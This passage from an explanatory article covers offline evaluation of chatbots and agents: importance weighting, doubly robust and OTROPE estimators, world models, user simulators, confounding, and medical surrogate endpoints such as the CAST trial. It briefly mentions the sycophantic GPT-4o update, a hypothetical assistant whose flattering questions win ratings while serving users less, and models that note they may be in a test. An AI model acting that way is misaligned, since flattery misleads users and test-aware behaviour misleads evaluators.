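$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a)$$

This method needs no logging probabilities, but it is unbiased only if the model's errors average out over the candidate's choices. The model learns mostly from actions the old assistant preferred, so its predictions may be poor for those the candidate prefers.

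The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the same predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a) + w_i\,\big(y_i - \hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

The estimator is unbiased if the weights are right, because the second term then cancels the model's error on average. It is also unbiased if the model is right, because the second term then averages zero whatever the weights are. When both are wrong, its bias is the average product of the two errors, as Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) proved in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*.

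Suppose the model predicts that users will rate 75% of questions as good, when the true figure is 70%. Suppose also that the company believes the old assistant asked questions 25% of the time, when it really asked them 20% of the time. The table shows what each method would estimate from a very large log. The correct answer is 0.67.

| Estimator | Only the model wrong | Only the probabilities wrong | Both wrong |
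|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.670 | 0.584 | 0.584 |
| Self-normalised | 0.670 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Direct method | 0.705 | 0.670 | 0.705 |
| Doubly robust | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.677 |

Dudík and colleagues also compared the methods on nine classification datasets where they knew the logging probabilities. Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. The direct method was much more biased because its simple linear model fitted the data badly.

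### Long conversations

Unequal weights waste data, because a few heavily weighted records determine most of the estimate. A common measure of the loss, which Owen (2018) presents in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, is the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{e} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision. In the career adviser's log, the squared weight averages 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 3.5² = 2.5625, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 390.

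So far, every reply has had its own rating. If users give only one rating at the end, or if early replies affect what happens later, the unit of evaluation is the whole conversation. Its weight is the product of the weights of its turns. Over ten turns in which the assistants choose independently with the same probabilities as before, the mean squared weight is

$$2.5625^{10} \approx 12{,}200$$

Dividing 1,000 conversations by this figure gives less than a tenth of one effective conversation. The effective sample size of an actual log is never below one, so a handful of conversations would determine the result. The company would need about 4.8 million conversations to get the same precision as it did from 1,000 single replies.

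Overlap still holds, since the old assistant could ask ten questions in a row. But about 65% of the candidate's conversations would contain seven or more questions, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of the old assistant's. Researchers call this problem the *curse of horizon*. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that the weights grow exponentially with the length of the interaction. Owen gives a project-planning example in which each simulated project has ten tasks of random length and its weight is a product of ten ratios. In one attempt, 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, and a single project had 43% of the total weight.

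The doubly robust estimator uses the same products, so it avoids the problem only to the extent that its model can already predict how whole conversations turn out.

### Free text

A chatbot writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The curse of horizon therefore applies even within a single reply. If the squared ratio of the two assistants' probabilities averages just 1.05 at each token, regardless of the tokens before it, the squared ratio for a whole 200-token reply averages about 17,300.

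*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested importance weighting on 4,961 prompts that people had written to chatbots. The logging policy was the language model Llama 3.3 70B, and the candidates included a larger model and the same model with different instructions. For the candidates that differed from the logging policy, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. For an exact copy of the logging policy, it should have been 100% but was 26%, because the probabilities the software recomputed for the logged replies were unreliable.

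Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%. The estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs of assistants correctly, slightly worse than chance. Smoothing made the weights more equal but could not add the missing kinds of reply. For the changed candidates, only 19% to 49% of logged replies fell in the region that contained 90% of the candidate's own replies. A high effective sample size therefore does not show that a log covers the kinds of reply a new assistant would give.

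Candidates that use the same language model as the old assistant can also have this problem. One example is a *best-of-N* policy, which generates $N$ replies and returns the one with the highest automatic score. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the effective sample size on a set of maths problems fell from 3,973 prompts at $N = 1$ to about 25 at $N = 256$.

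One solution is to restrict the assistant's actions. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, had a language model choose among 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. This let them calculate the exact probability of every action, and they estimated from hospital records that their policy would do better than the clinicians had. A second model wrote an explanation only after the choice, so the wording could not affect the treatment, whereas much of a career adviser's help is in the wording.

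Unlike hospitals and advertisers, chatbot developers can run the candidate on old prompts and read its replies without showing them to anyone. But they don't have people's scores for those replies. Landesberg and Narayan had a cheap AI judge score the new replies and calibrated its scores against a smaller number of expensive ones. This method ranked 94% of pairs correctly, but the expensive scores came from GPT-5, so the figure measures agreement with another AI model rather than with users.

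### Matching new replies to old ones

*OTROPE*, a method that Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) introduced in a paper called *OTROPE*, starts from new replies in the same way but corrects the judges with people's scores of old replies. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be old prompts and replies with human scores $y_i$, let $\tilde z_1, \dots, \tilde z_N$ be prompts with the candidate's replies, and let $\hat g$ be the AI judges' prediction of the human score. The estimate is

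$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(y_i - \hat g(z_i)\big)$$

This has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, but the weights come from similarities between texts rather than from probabilities. The method represents each prompt and reply as an *embedding*, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then uses *optimal transport*, a technique for moving one set of points onto another with the least total movement, to choose the weights that make the old replies most closely resemble the new ones. The simplest version matches each new reply with the nearest old one, and $w_i$ is the share of new replies matched with old reply $i$. Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version that is faster to compute.

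Suppose the judges overrate flattering replies by 0.3 and score all others correctly. A tenth of the old replies flatter the user, but half of the new ones do. If the judges give the new replies an average of 0.80, subtracting their average error on the old replies, 0.03, gives 0.77. Matching the old replies to the new ones puts half of the weight on flattering replies, which raises the correction to 0.15 and gives the correct estimate of 0.65.

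The method requires the embeddings of old and new replies to overlap, which is a much weaker condition than overlap between exact texts. It also requires the judges' errors to change smoothly, so that replies with similar embeddings have similar errors. This may fail where a small change of wording matters a great deal. In their work on agents, Liu and colleagues point out that two texts that differ only by a negation may have similar embeddings. For a career adviser, that negation may be the difference between advising someone to resign and advising them not to. If the judges are accurate, the estimate is accurate even when the matching is poor.

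The matching also needs a lot of data if replies vary in many ways. The part of the error that depends on the number of human scores, $n$, shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $d_0$ is roughly the number of dimensions in which replies vary. With ten dimensions, halving this part of the error takes 1,024 times as many scores.

Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on human comparisons of chatbot replies, estimating how often people preferred the candidate's reply to another model's. With GPT-4 as the candidate and a majority vote of small AI judges, OTROPE's estimates were off by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The doubly robust estimator was off by 13.0 points, and a single much larger judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, by 15.3. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on another dataset, the errors were 8.8 points for OTROPE and 12.5 for the doubly robust estimator, but OTROPE's error varied far more from run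 to run. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with simple word counts, OTROPE had the lowest error, or tied for it, in three of four tests.

These tests all used single replies. In a longer conversation, the candidate's first reply changes what the user writes next, so the company cannot generate the rest of the conversation from the old prompts alone.

### Simulated environments for agents

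To evaluate longer interactions, Liu and colleagues use a *world model*, a program that learns from logs how an environment responds to actions. Their candidate is an *agent*, an AI system that acts over many steps, for example by searching a shop's website and clicking on products. The world model generates an observation, the agent chooses an action, and the world model generates the next observation. Another part of the model predicts the reward at each step. The estimate is the average total reward over many simulated runs, so the method needs no importance weights.

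The world model generates each observation in compressed form, all at once instead of word by word, which prevents an early wrong word from distorting the rest. Three criteria guide the generation: whether the observation is plausible given the history, whether it fits the action just taken, and whether it leads to situations where the logged continuations contain actions the candidate would be likely to take. The third criterion is questionable because a real website's response does not depend on what the candidate will do later. It may put the candidate in familiar situations too often and so inflate its estimated value. However, removing this criterion made the rankings worse in an online shopping task, so it seems useful for ranking even if it distorts the values.

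Liu and colleagues tested the method in four environments, covering question answering, science tasks, household tasks and shopping. They compared the estimated ranking of the candidates with their true ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a reversed order. The method averaged 0.82 over six comparisons, ranging from 0.67 to 0.90. Self-normalised weighting averaged 0.48, the doubly robust estimator −0.15 and plain importance weighting −0.61. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the high results for self-normalised weighting to ties that arose when weights became too small for the computer to represent.

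These results are encouraging, but five of the six comparisons had only five candidates each. The candidates were versions of one agent that took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Ranking them is probably easier than ranking two competent assistants. The uncertainty was also large, with a 95% interval from −0.91 to 1.00 in one household task. The method assumes that the logs show how the environment responds in the situations the candidate would reach. Even if they do, errors can build up from step to step, and Liu and colleagues give no bound on the total. For a career adviser, the method would have to simulate the user, who is harder to model than a shop's website.

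### A deployed health coach

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied off-policy evaluation to an assistant with real users. Seven students uploaded data from their phones' health app and talked over several days to a coach built on the language model Qwen3. The coach could run code to analyse their data, search the web, or send emails such as reminders. The log contained 350 turns, and the students rated 280 of them from one to five stars.

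Ozolcer and Bae left the language model unchanged and evaluated two choices at each turn: which tool to use, if any, and whether to reply concisely or in detail. Evaluating these choices instead of the exact text of the replies kept the set of actions small. The system had not saved the probabilities of its choices, so they reconstructed them by fitting a model to the log. The fitted model's predictions differed from the observed frequencies by about 0.16 on average for tools and 0.05 for style. They capped the weights at 50 to limit the influence of single turns.

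The *objective score* in the table is +1 for a successful use of a tool, −1 for a failed one and 0 for no tool, plus a small amount for qualities such as speed and clarity. Ozolcer and Bae estimated it with the self-normalised method. They estimated satisfaction, in standardised units, with a doubly robust estimator that also corrects for missing ratings. The weighted total combines the components in fixed proportions that depend on the user's health literacy, the ability to find and use health information. The tool's success gets half of the weight for users with high literacy, while users' own ratings get 60% for those with low literacy.

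| Policy | Objective score | Satisfaction | Weighted total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Use tools by simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Same rules, adjusted for literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool had the highest weighted total, and Ozolcer and Bae describe it as the best policy on average. But never using a tool did better on the objective score and satisfaction. The columns use different weights and estimators, so they do not sum to the total, and which policy ranks first depends on how the total combines them. The intervals for the two policies also overlap.

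Ozolcer and Bae then divided the students by health literacy and by self-efficacy, their confidence that they can handle difficulties. The next table shows the estimated effect of always using a tool instead of never using one.

| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Change in objective score | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
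| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

Only one group was more satisfied, and users with low literacy and high self-efficacy did worse on both measures. A company that looked only at the weighted total would have chosen a policy that harmed them. But the study split seven students into four groups, so at least one group had only one member, and differences between groups may just be differences between individuals. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge that the sample is small and that the reconstructed probabilities may have biased the estimates.

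They also evaluated each turn separately and do not claim to have estimated the value of whole conversations. This avoids the curse of horizon but ignores any effect of a reply on later turns. Such effects could matter here, because average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from the fifteenth turn on, and the analysis cannot show whether early replies contributed to the fall.

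### The score and the hidden objective

All these methods estimate the average of whatever score the company logged. In the proof that importance weighting is unbiased, $y$ can be any number attached to a record, such as a rating, the length of a session or a measure of well-being. The gap between the estimated score and the policy value is

$$V_y(\pi) - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,y - R\,]$$

where $R$ is the worth of the outcome by the hidden objective. The log contains no $R$, so better weights and more records leave this gap unchanged. When OpenAI tested its sycophantic update of GPT-4o, it measured users' reactions to the new version directly. A perfect off-policy estimate of the same reactions would have given the same misleading result without the test.

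Suppose that in the career adviser's log, 60% of direct answers serve the user, the same as the share with good ratings. Only 50% of questions serve the user, but users rate 70% of them as good because they enjoy being asked about themselves. The candidate's average rating is then 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the old assistant, exactly as the company estimated. But the share of replies that serve the user falls from 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58 to 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.53. A million more ratings would make the company more certain of the average rating, but would not help it detect this fall.

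## Self-selected users and simulated users

Importance weighting requires the company to know how likely the old assistant was to take each logged action. But many chatbots let users choose between versions, and people who choose different versions may also differ in how easy they are to help. This is *confounding*, where a common cause affects both which assistant people use and how they fare.

Suppose 2,000 people use the career adviser, and 1,000 choose version A and 1,000 choose version B. Half of the 2,000 have almost decided what to do before they start, and the other half are torn. Decided users are easier to please, and most of them choose B because it is faster. The log records each user's version and rating, but not how decided the user was.

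| Users | Good ratings for A | Good ratings for B |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | 90% of 200 users | 85% of 800 users |
| Torn | 60% of 800 users | 50% of 200 users |
| Everyone who chose the version | 66% | 78% |
| Everyone, if all 2,000 had used it | 75% | 67.5% |

A does better with both kinds of user. B still has the higher average in the log, because four fifths of its users were easy to please.

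### A log, an experiment and a replay

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) addresses this problem by combining three sources of data. The *log* is large, but its users chose which version to use. In the *experiment*, the company assigns versions at random and collects scores for the replies, but the experiment is small because it is costly and disrupts people's use of the product. The *replay* runs each version on stored prompts and saves the replies, which no user has scored.

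Let $\mu_E(x,a)$ be the average score in the experiment for reply $a$ to prompt $x$. The value of a version $\pi$, as measured by that score, is then

$$V_y(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mu_E(x,a)\right]$$

The replay shows which replies the version gives, and the experiment shows how users score them. Jin and Syrgkanis proved that, under the assumptions below, this formula gives the average score the version would receive if everyone used it. The formula does not use the log because the log's scores for a reply come from people who chose the version that wrote it. If people who like short replies choose a terse version and rate it highly, the log's scores for those replies will be higher than the scores everyone else would give.

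| Assumption | Why the theorem needs it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment assigns versions at random | Users' hidden traits then have no influence on which version they get | Users switch back to their favourite version |
| The replay gives the same replies as real use, and the experiment covers replies of those kinds | The company can then score the replayed replies | The replay leaves out what the assistant remembers about the user |
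| Similar users give the same reply the same scores in the experiment as after release | Scores from the experiment then apply to everyone | Users are more critical when they know they are in a trial |
| Given the prompt and the version, the reply does not depend on the user's hidden traits | The users who see a reply are then typical of those who send that prompt | The assistant has already learned about the user from earlier messages |
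| The experiment has the same mix of prompts as the population of interest | The company can then average over prompts | Only enthusiasts take part |

The proof first shows that the reply is unrelated to the user's hidden traits once the prompt is fixed, because the experiment assigns versions at random and the reply depends only on the prompt, the version and further chance. The average score for a reply is therefore what typical senders of that prompt would give it. Averaging these scores over the replayed replies, and then over prompts, gives the version's value. The version must also affect scores only through its replies, so a label reading "new and improved" could bias the comparison.

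For versions in the experiment, a plain average of each group's scores would also be unbiased, but very noisy if the groups are small. The formula makes better use of the data, because a rating of one version's reply also helps predict how users would score similar replies from another version. Data from the log can improve these predictions but may bring back some of the log's bias.

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods that use the log to different degrees. In one test, each method recommended one of 20 summarising systems for each news article. The table shows how far five of the methods fell short of the best choice, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the log held 2,000 ratings.

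| Method | 20 ratings from the experiment | 200 ratings from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Log and experiment pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Log, with a correction from the experiment | 0.0200 | 0.0133 |
| Experiment, with text features learned from the log | 0.0330 | 0.0184 |

The log helped when the experiment was very small, but with 200 ratings, using the experiment alone worked slightly better. In a second test, on software repairs, the best method depended on what the score measured. Learning features from the log worked well when the score mostly reflected qualities such as the size of the repair. Methods that used the log's scores did better when the score mostly reflected whether the repair worked.

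These tests used real outputs from AI systems, but the researchers constructed the logs and experiments by resampling those outputs and inventing types of user. The results therefore compare the methods without testing the theorem or showing how much confounding there is among real users. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend a live randomised test before any deployment decision.

They also limit the theorem to single replies from an assistant that has no memory. In a longer conversation, how worried the accountant is may affect whether she mentions her mortgage, which affects the next reply. Her hidden state then affects the replies as well as the rating, so the proof no longer works.

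### Replayed prompts and real accounts

Even for a single prompt, a replay may differ from what users see. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in to their own accounts, paste in 13 prompts and copy the replies into a survey. They also ran the prompts many times on the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no memory of earlier conversations.

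The two sets of replies differed on every dimension the researchers measured. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the offline replies but only 35% of those from users' accounts, and Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%. Replies from users' accounts were more varied on all nine recommendation questions. On one multiple-choice medical question, users received all four possible answers, including some that never appeared offline. The researchers had picked questions on which the offline answers already varied, so this result does not show how often a user's account changes a factual answer.

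Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to personalisation, since ChatGPT stores information about its users and Gemini can use their search history. Other features of the chat products, such as their built-in instructions, may also have contributed. The study measured how replies vary but did not assess which replies served users better.

A developer could make the replay more realistic by saving each user's stored memory along with the prompt. Jin and Syrgkanis require the recorded context to include everything that affects the reply. But a memory built up over months of using A may differ from the one the same person would have built up with B.

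### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

A company with only a log can still use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how much confounding it would take to overturn a ranking. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) describes the general approach, which is to define a set of possible hidden causes and calculate the policy value under the worst of them.

One way to define the set, which *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses, is to limit how much a hidden trait $u$ can change the odds of a choice. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that someone with recorded context $x$ chooses B, and $e(x,u)$ the probability if the person also has trait $u$. The *marginal sensitivity model* assumes that

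$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{e(x,u)\,/\,(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))} \le \Gamma$$

If $\Gamma$ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the career adviser's log, users overall were equally likely to choose either version, so the odds of choosing B were 1. Among decided users, 80% chose B, so their odds were 4. The true $\Gamma$ is therefore 4, but the company cannot know this because it did not record which users were decided.

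An evaluator can still calculate how much self-selection would erase B's lead. If people who rate every reply as bad made up 34% of A's users and 22% of B's, the log would look as it does even if the two versions were equally good. These people choose A over B with odds of 34 to 22, or about 1.55, so a $\Gamma$ of 1.55 is enough to explain the difference, and any larger value could reverse the ranking. If $\Gamma$ is 1.5, B's true advantage is between about 1 and 24 percentage points. If $\Gamma$ is 3, it is between −21 and 41.

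*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate if the range is narrow and collecting data to resolve the confounding if the range is wide. For the career adviser, that would mean running an experiment or asking users how decided they are.

The *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced and *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains, is a simpler measure. It starts from the ratio of the two rates, $RR$, which here is 78/66 ≈ 1.18:

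$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} \approx 1.65$$

A hidden trait could explain the difference if it were 1.65 times as common among B's users and made a good rating 1.65 times as likely. Either figure could be lower if the other were higher. Being decided was four times as common among B's users, and it made a good rating 1.5 times as likely with A and 1.7 times as likely with B, which is more than enough to explain the difference.

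Neither calculation measures how strong the hidden causes are. In a bail example, *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) gives one range for a hidden factor that doubles both the odds of getting bail and the odds of failing to appear at trial, and another for a factor that triples them. Someone has to decide which strength is plausible, and the paper notes that analysts using such methods must adjust these settings by hand for each dataset.

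Hidden causes can distort estimates more in long conversations, because the weights of the turns are multiplied. If a hidden cause can distort each turn's weight by a factor of 1.2, it can distort the product of ten weights by a factor of $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati et al., 2020) shows that even a little confounding at every decision can heavily bias an estimate. The paper's method gives useful bounds when the hidden cause mainly affects one decision. That condition may hold for users who choose a version once, at the start, but not for users who switch whenever a reply disappoints them.

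### Building and testing simulated users

To evaluate a new assistant over whole conversations without a live trial, a company can use a *user simulator*, a program (usually a language model) that plays the user. The developer gives the simulator a description of a person and a task, and it writes each message after reading the conversation so far. The simulator or another model may then rate the assistant.

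Simulated users are often too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The same assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-4o, playing a customer, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and almost never wrote a short one. An automatic check of the final database determined whether a task counted as a success, but the people themselves considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful.

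The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested one assistant with four simulators, and its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The paper also compared simulated and real users on a smaller set of tasks. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the assistant succeeded with only 39.0% of real users in the United States. On tasks where it never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of them. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because each task had only five simulated runs. The simulations predicted the assistant's success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, so testing with them could miss an assistant's failures with particular groups.

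Some 2026 models also write that they may be in a test, which makes their behavior in real use harder to predict from test results.

More detailed descriptions of users can improve simulators. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations in which people worked with an AI assistant on a maths problem or a document. They judged simulators by whether their messages resembled people's and whether the resulting ratings of assistants agreed with people's. Without a detailed profile, simulated maths students wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 15.5 for real ones. When the researchers gave each simulator a profile of a real user's knowledge, preferences, writing style and other traits, the rank correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. These correlations are for ratings averaged over groups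 of conversations. Individual ratings vary a lot, and two people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant gave it different ratings 78.5% of the time.

Dou and colleagues had a language model extract each profile from the user's finished conversation. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, warn that a description written afterwards also reflects what the assistant did. A user may seem "easily frustrated" because the original assistant was unhelpful. A simulator given that label may then act annoyed with a much better assistant. Some of the improvement in *SimulatorArena* may come from this effect, since a profile could contain clues about how well the original assistant did.

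Tennenholtz and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that recommends one of two items. Users buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. Suppose a developer labels each conversation "buys" or "leaves" and trains a simulator to follow these labels. A new assistant always recommends the first item, so its true success rate is 80%. But if the developer draws labels in the same proportions as before, half of the simulated users still leave, and the estimated success rate is 50%.

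They propose using only traits that were fixed before the conversation, or updating the simulated user's state at each turn based on the conversation so far. The developer can also give the simulator a description of the assistant. In a test with a very terse shopping assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per message. A simulator that relied on labels from finished conversations wrote 25.4, and one that combined turn-by-turn states with a description of the assistant wrote 11.8. Simulated users can still behave differently from real ones in other ways. In a set of general chatbot conversations, 48.4% of real users refined their requests step by step, compared with 30.2% of simulated users with turn-by-turn states.

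### Who writes the simulated user's goal

A simulated user also needs a goal. *LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) generates goals from a model of human reasoning based on beliefs, desires and intentions. The program gives each simulated person a profile, a location, a time and the weather, and a language model predicts what might be happening in that person's life. The program then retrieves nine possible goals, removes any that do not fit the situation, ranks the rest, and picks one at random, favouring those ranked higher. Another part of the program tracks the person's memory and emotions and writes their messages.

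The resulting test covers 1,200 situations. Assistants are much better at recognising goals that the user states than goals they have to infer: GPT-5 scored 79.5 out of 100 on stated goals and 52.2 on inferred ones. To test the simulator itself, Duan and colleagues asked AI judges and human annotators whether its messages matched the assigned intention, and scores were above 94 out of 100. This shows that the simulator expresses the intentions it is assigned, but a real person in the same situation might want something else.

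Comparisons with real people can have the same limitation. Participants in the two customer-service studies acted out goals from written instructions, so a simulator that matched them perfectly would be good at imitating people playing a role. *SimulatorArena* came closer to ordinary use because people chose their own problem or topic and gave their own ratings.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the goal that a simulator's author writes down. Even if the simulated user behaves exactly like a person with that goal, the test measures the policy's value under $\hat\theta$ rather than under the hidden objective $\theta$. The objective is visible only because the author has assumed what it is. If the author instead infers the goal from a real conversation, the same behaviour can fit several goals, and the assistant in that conversation may have influenced what the user said.

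Suppose two people each write a simulated accountant who opens by asking whether to take the place on the teacher-training course. The first accountant wants to resign this month, and the second wants a decision she will still endorse after reflection. By the invented scores for the real accountant, version B would win the test with the first simulated accountant by 8 to 5, and version A would win the test with the second by 7 to 4.

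## How medicine tests a substitute for the outcome that matters

User ratings and simulated goals are substitutes for something an evaluator cannot observe. Medical researchers also use substitutes, often because the outcome they care about takes years to appear. The *final outcome* is the result that matters in itself, such as survival. A *surrogate outcome* is an earlier or easier measure that researchers use in its place, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Researchers can check a surrogate against survival because deaths, unlike a user's hidden objective, eventually appear in the records.

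### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats. Doctors believed that these beats could set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic electrical activity that kills within minutes. Heart attack survivors with many extra beats did have an unusually high risk of sudden death. Hospitals had monitored and treated extra beats since the late 1960s, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, but for two decades they had no evidence that the treatment helped.

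By the 1980s, several drugs could suppress the extra beats. In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), Mike Lauer of the US National Institutes of Health recalls the reasoning: extra beats meant a higher risk of sudden death, so drugs that suppressed them should lower it. Doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions. Many thought the drugs so obviously worked that a trial would be unethical.

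Experts disagreed about the drugs more than the prescriptions suggest. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells Bennett Holman's history. The cardiologist Bernard Lown, who had promoted the theory that extra heartbeats lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, held a conference with drug companies on whether trials of the drugs had to count deaths or could count extra beats instead. By Holman's account, the cardiologist who led the conference had the companies' support and prevented critical discussion. The FDA accepted extra beats as the measure, although several of its members acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee a benefit.

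The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began enrolling patients in 1987. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs. The trial kept only those whose extra heartbeats fell by at least 80%, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. It then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The drug had therefore already improved the surrogate, extra heartbeats, in every patient who received it in the main part of the trial.

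*Preliminary report* (1989) found that, over an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients (7.7%) who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 (3.0%) who took a placebo. The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped giving patients the two drugs, and later stopped the trial of the third, moricizine, because it too increased deaths.

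### Prentice's definition and his criteria

Also in 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do to replace a final outcome. Let $Z$ be the treatment a patient receives, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the final outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate as a measure for which a test of whether treatment makes any difference to $S$ is also a valid test of whether it makes any difference to $T$. In symbols,

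$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

Here $f(S \mid Z)$ is the distribution of the surrogate among patients who receive treatment $Z$, and $f(S)$ is its distribution among all patients. If the two are equal, the treatment does not affect the surrogate.

Under this definition, a measure can be a surrogate for some treatments and not for others. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking could serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking classes, but not in a trial of a pill meant to prevent cancer in people who smoke.

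To check the definition directly, researchers would need many trials that measured both outcomes. Prentice therefore proposed separate criteria that they could check with less data:

$$f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(T \mid S) \ne f(T)$$

The first criterion requires that once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing the treatment does not help us predict the final outcome. The second requires the surrogate to have some power to predict the final outcome. The first is the more demanding, and its purpose is clear from the identity

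$$f(T \mid Z) = \int f(T \mid S, Z)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS$$

If the first criterion holds, we can drop $Z$ from the first factor on the right. If the treatment also makes no difference to the surrogate, we can drop $Z$ from the second factor. The right side then doesn't depend on the treatment, so the treatment makes no difference to the final outcome either.

A surrogate can meet both criteria and still violate the definition. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) constructed an example in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*. Their surrogate has three levels, and the chance of the final event at each level is the same with or without treatment.

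| Surrogate | Chance of the final event | Share of untreated patients | Share of treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| High | 80% | 30% | 50% |

Treatment changes the surrogate by moving patients from the middle to both extremes. But 56% of patients in each group have the final event, because the gains and losses cancel out. Prentice had excluded such cases with a further condition. He thought this condition would usually be harmless but said researchers should justify it.

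The CAST drugs have the opposite problem. They reduced extra beats and increased deaths, so a test for *any* difference gives the same answer for both, which satisfies the definition if we read it literally. But they fail the first criterion, because if a patient's risk had depended only on extra beats, and fewer extra beats meant a lower risk, the drugs would have reduced deaths. The criterion is therefore better than the definition alone at detecting this failure.

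Prentice's criterion is also hard to meet. He considered using advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that women within it were equally likely to die whether or not they had been screened. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general. He cited a large trial that achieved important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol between its two groups, but apparently not the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

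### How much of the effect a surrogate explains

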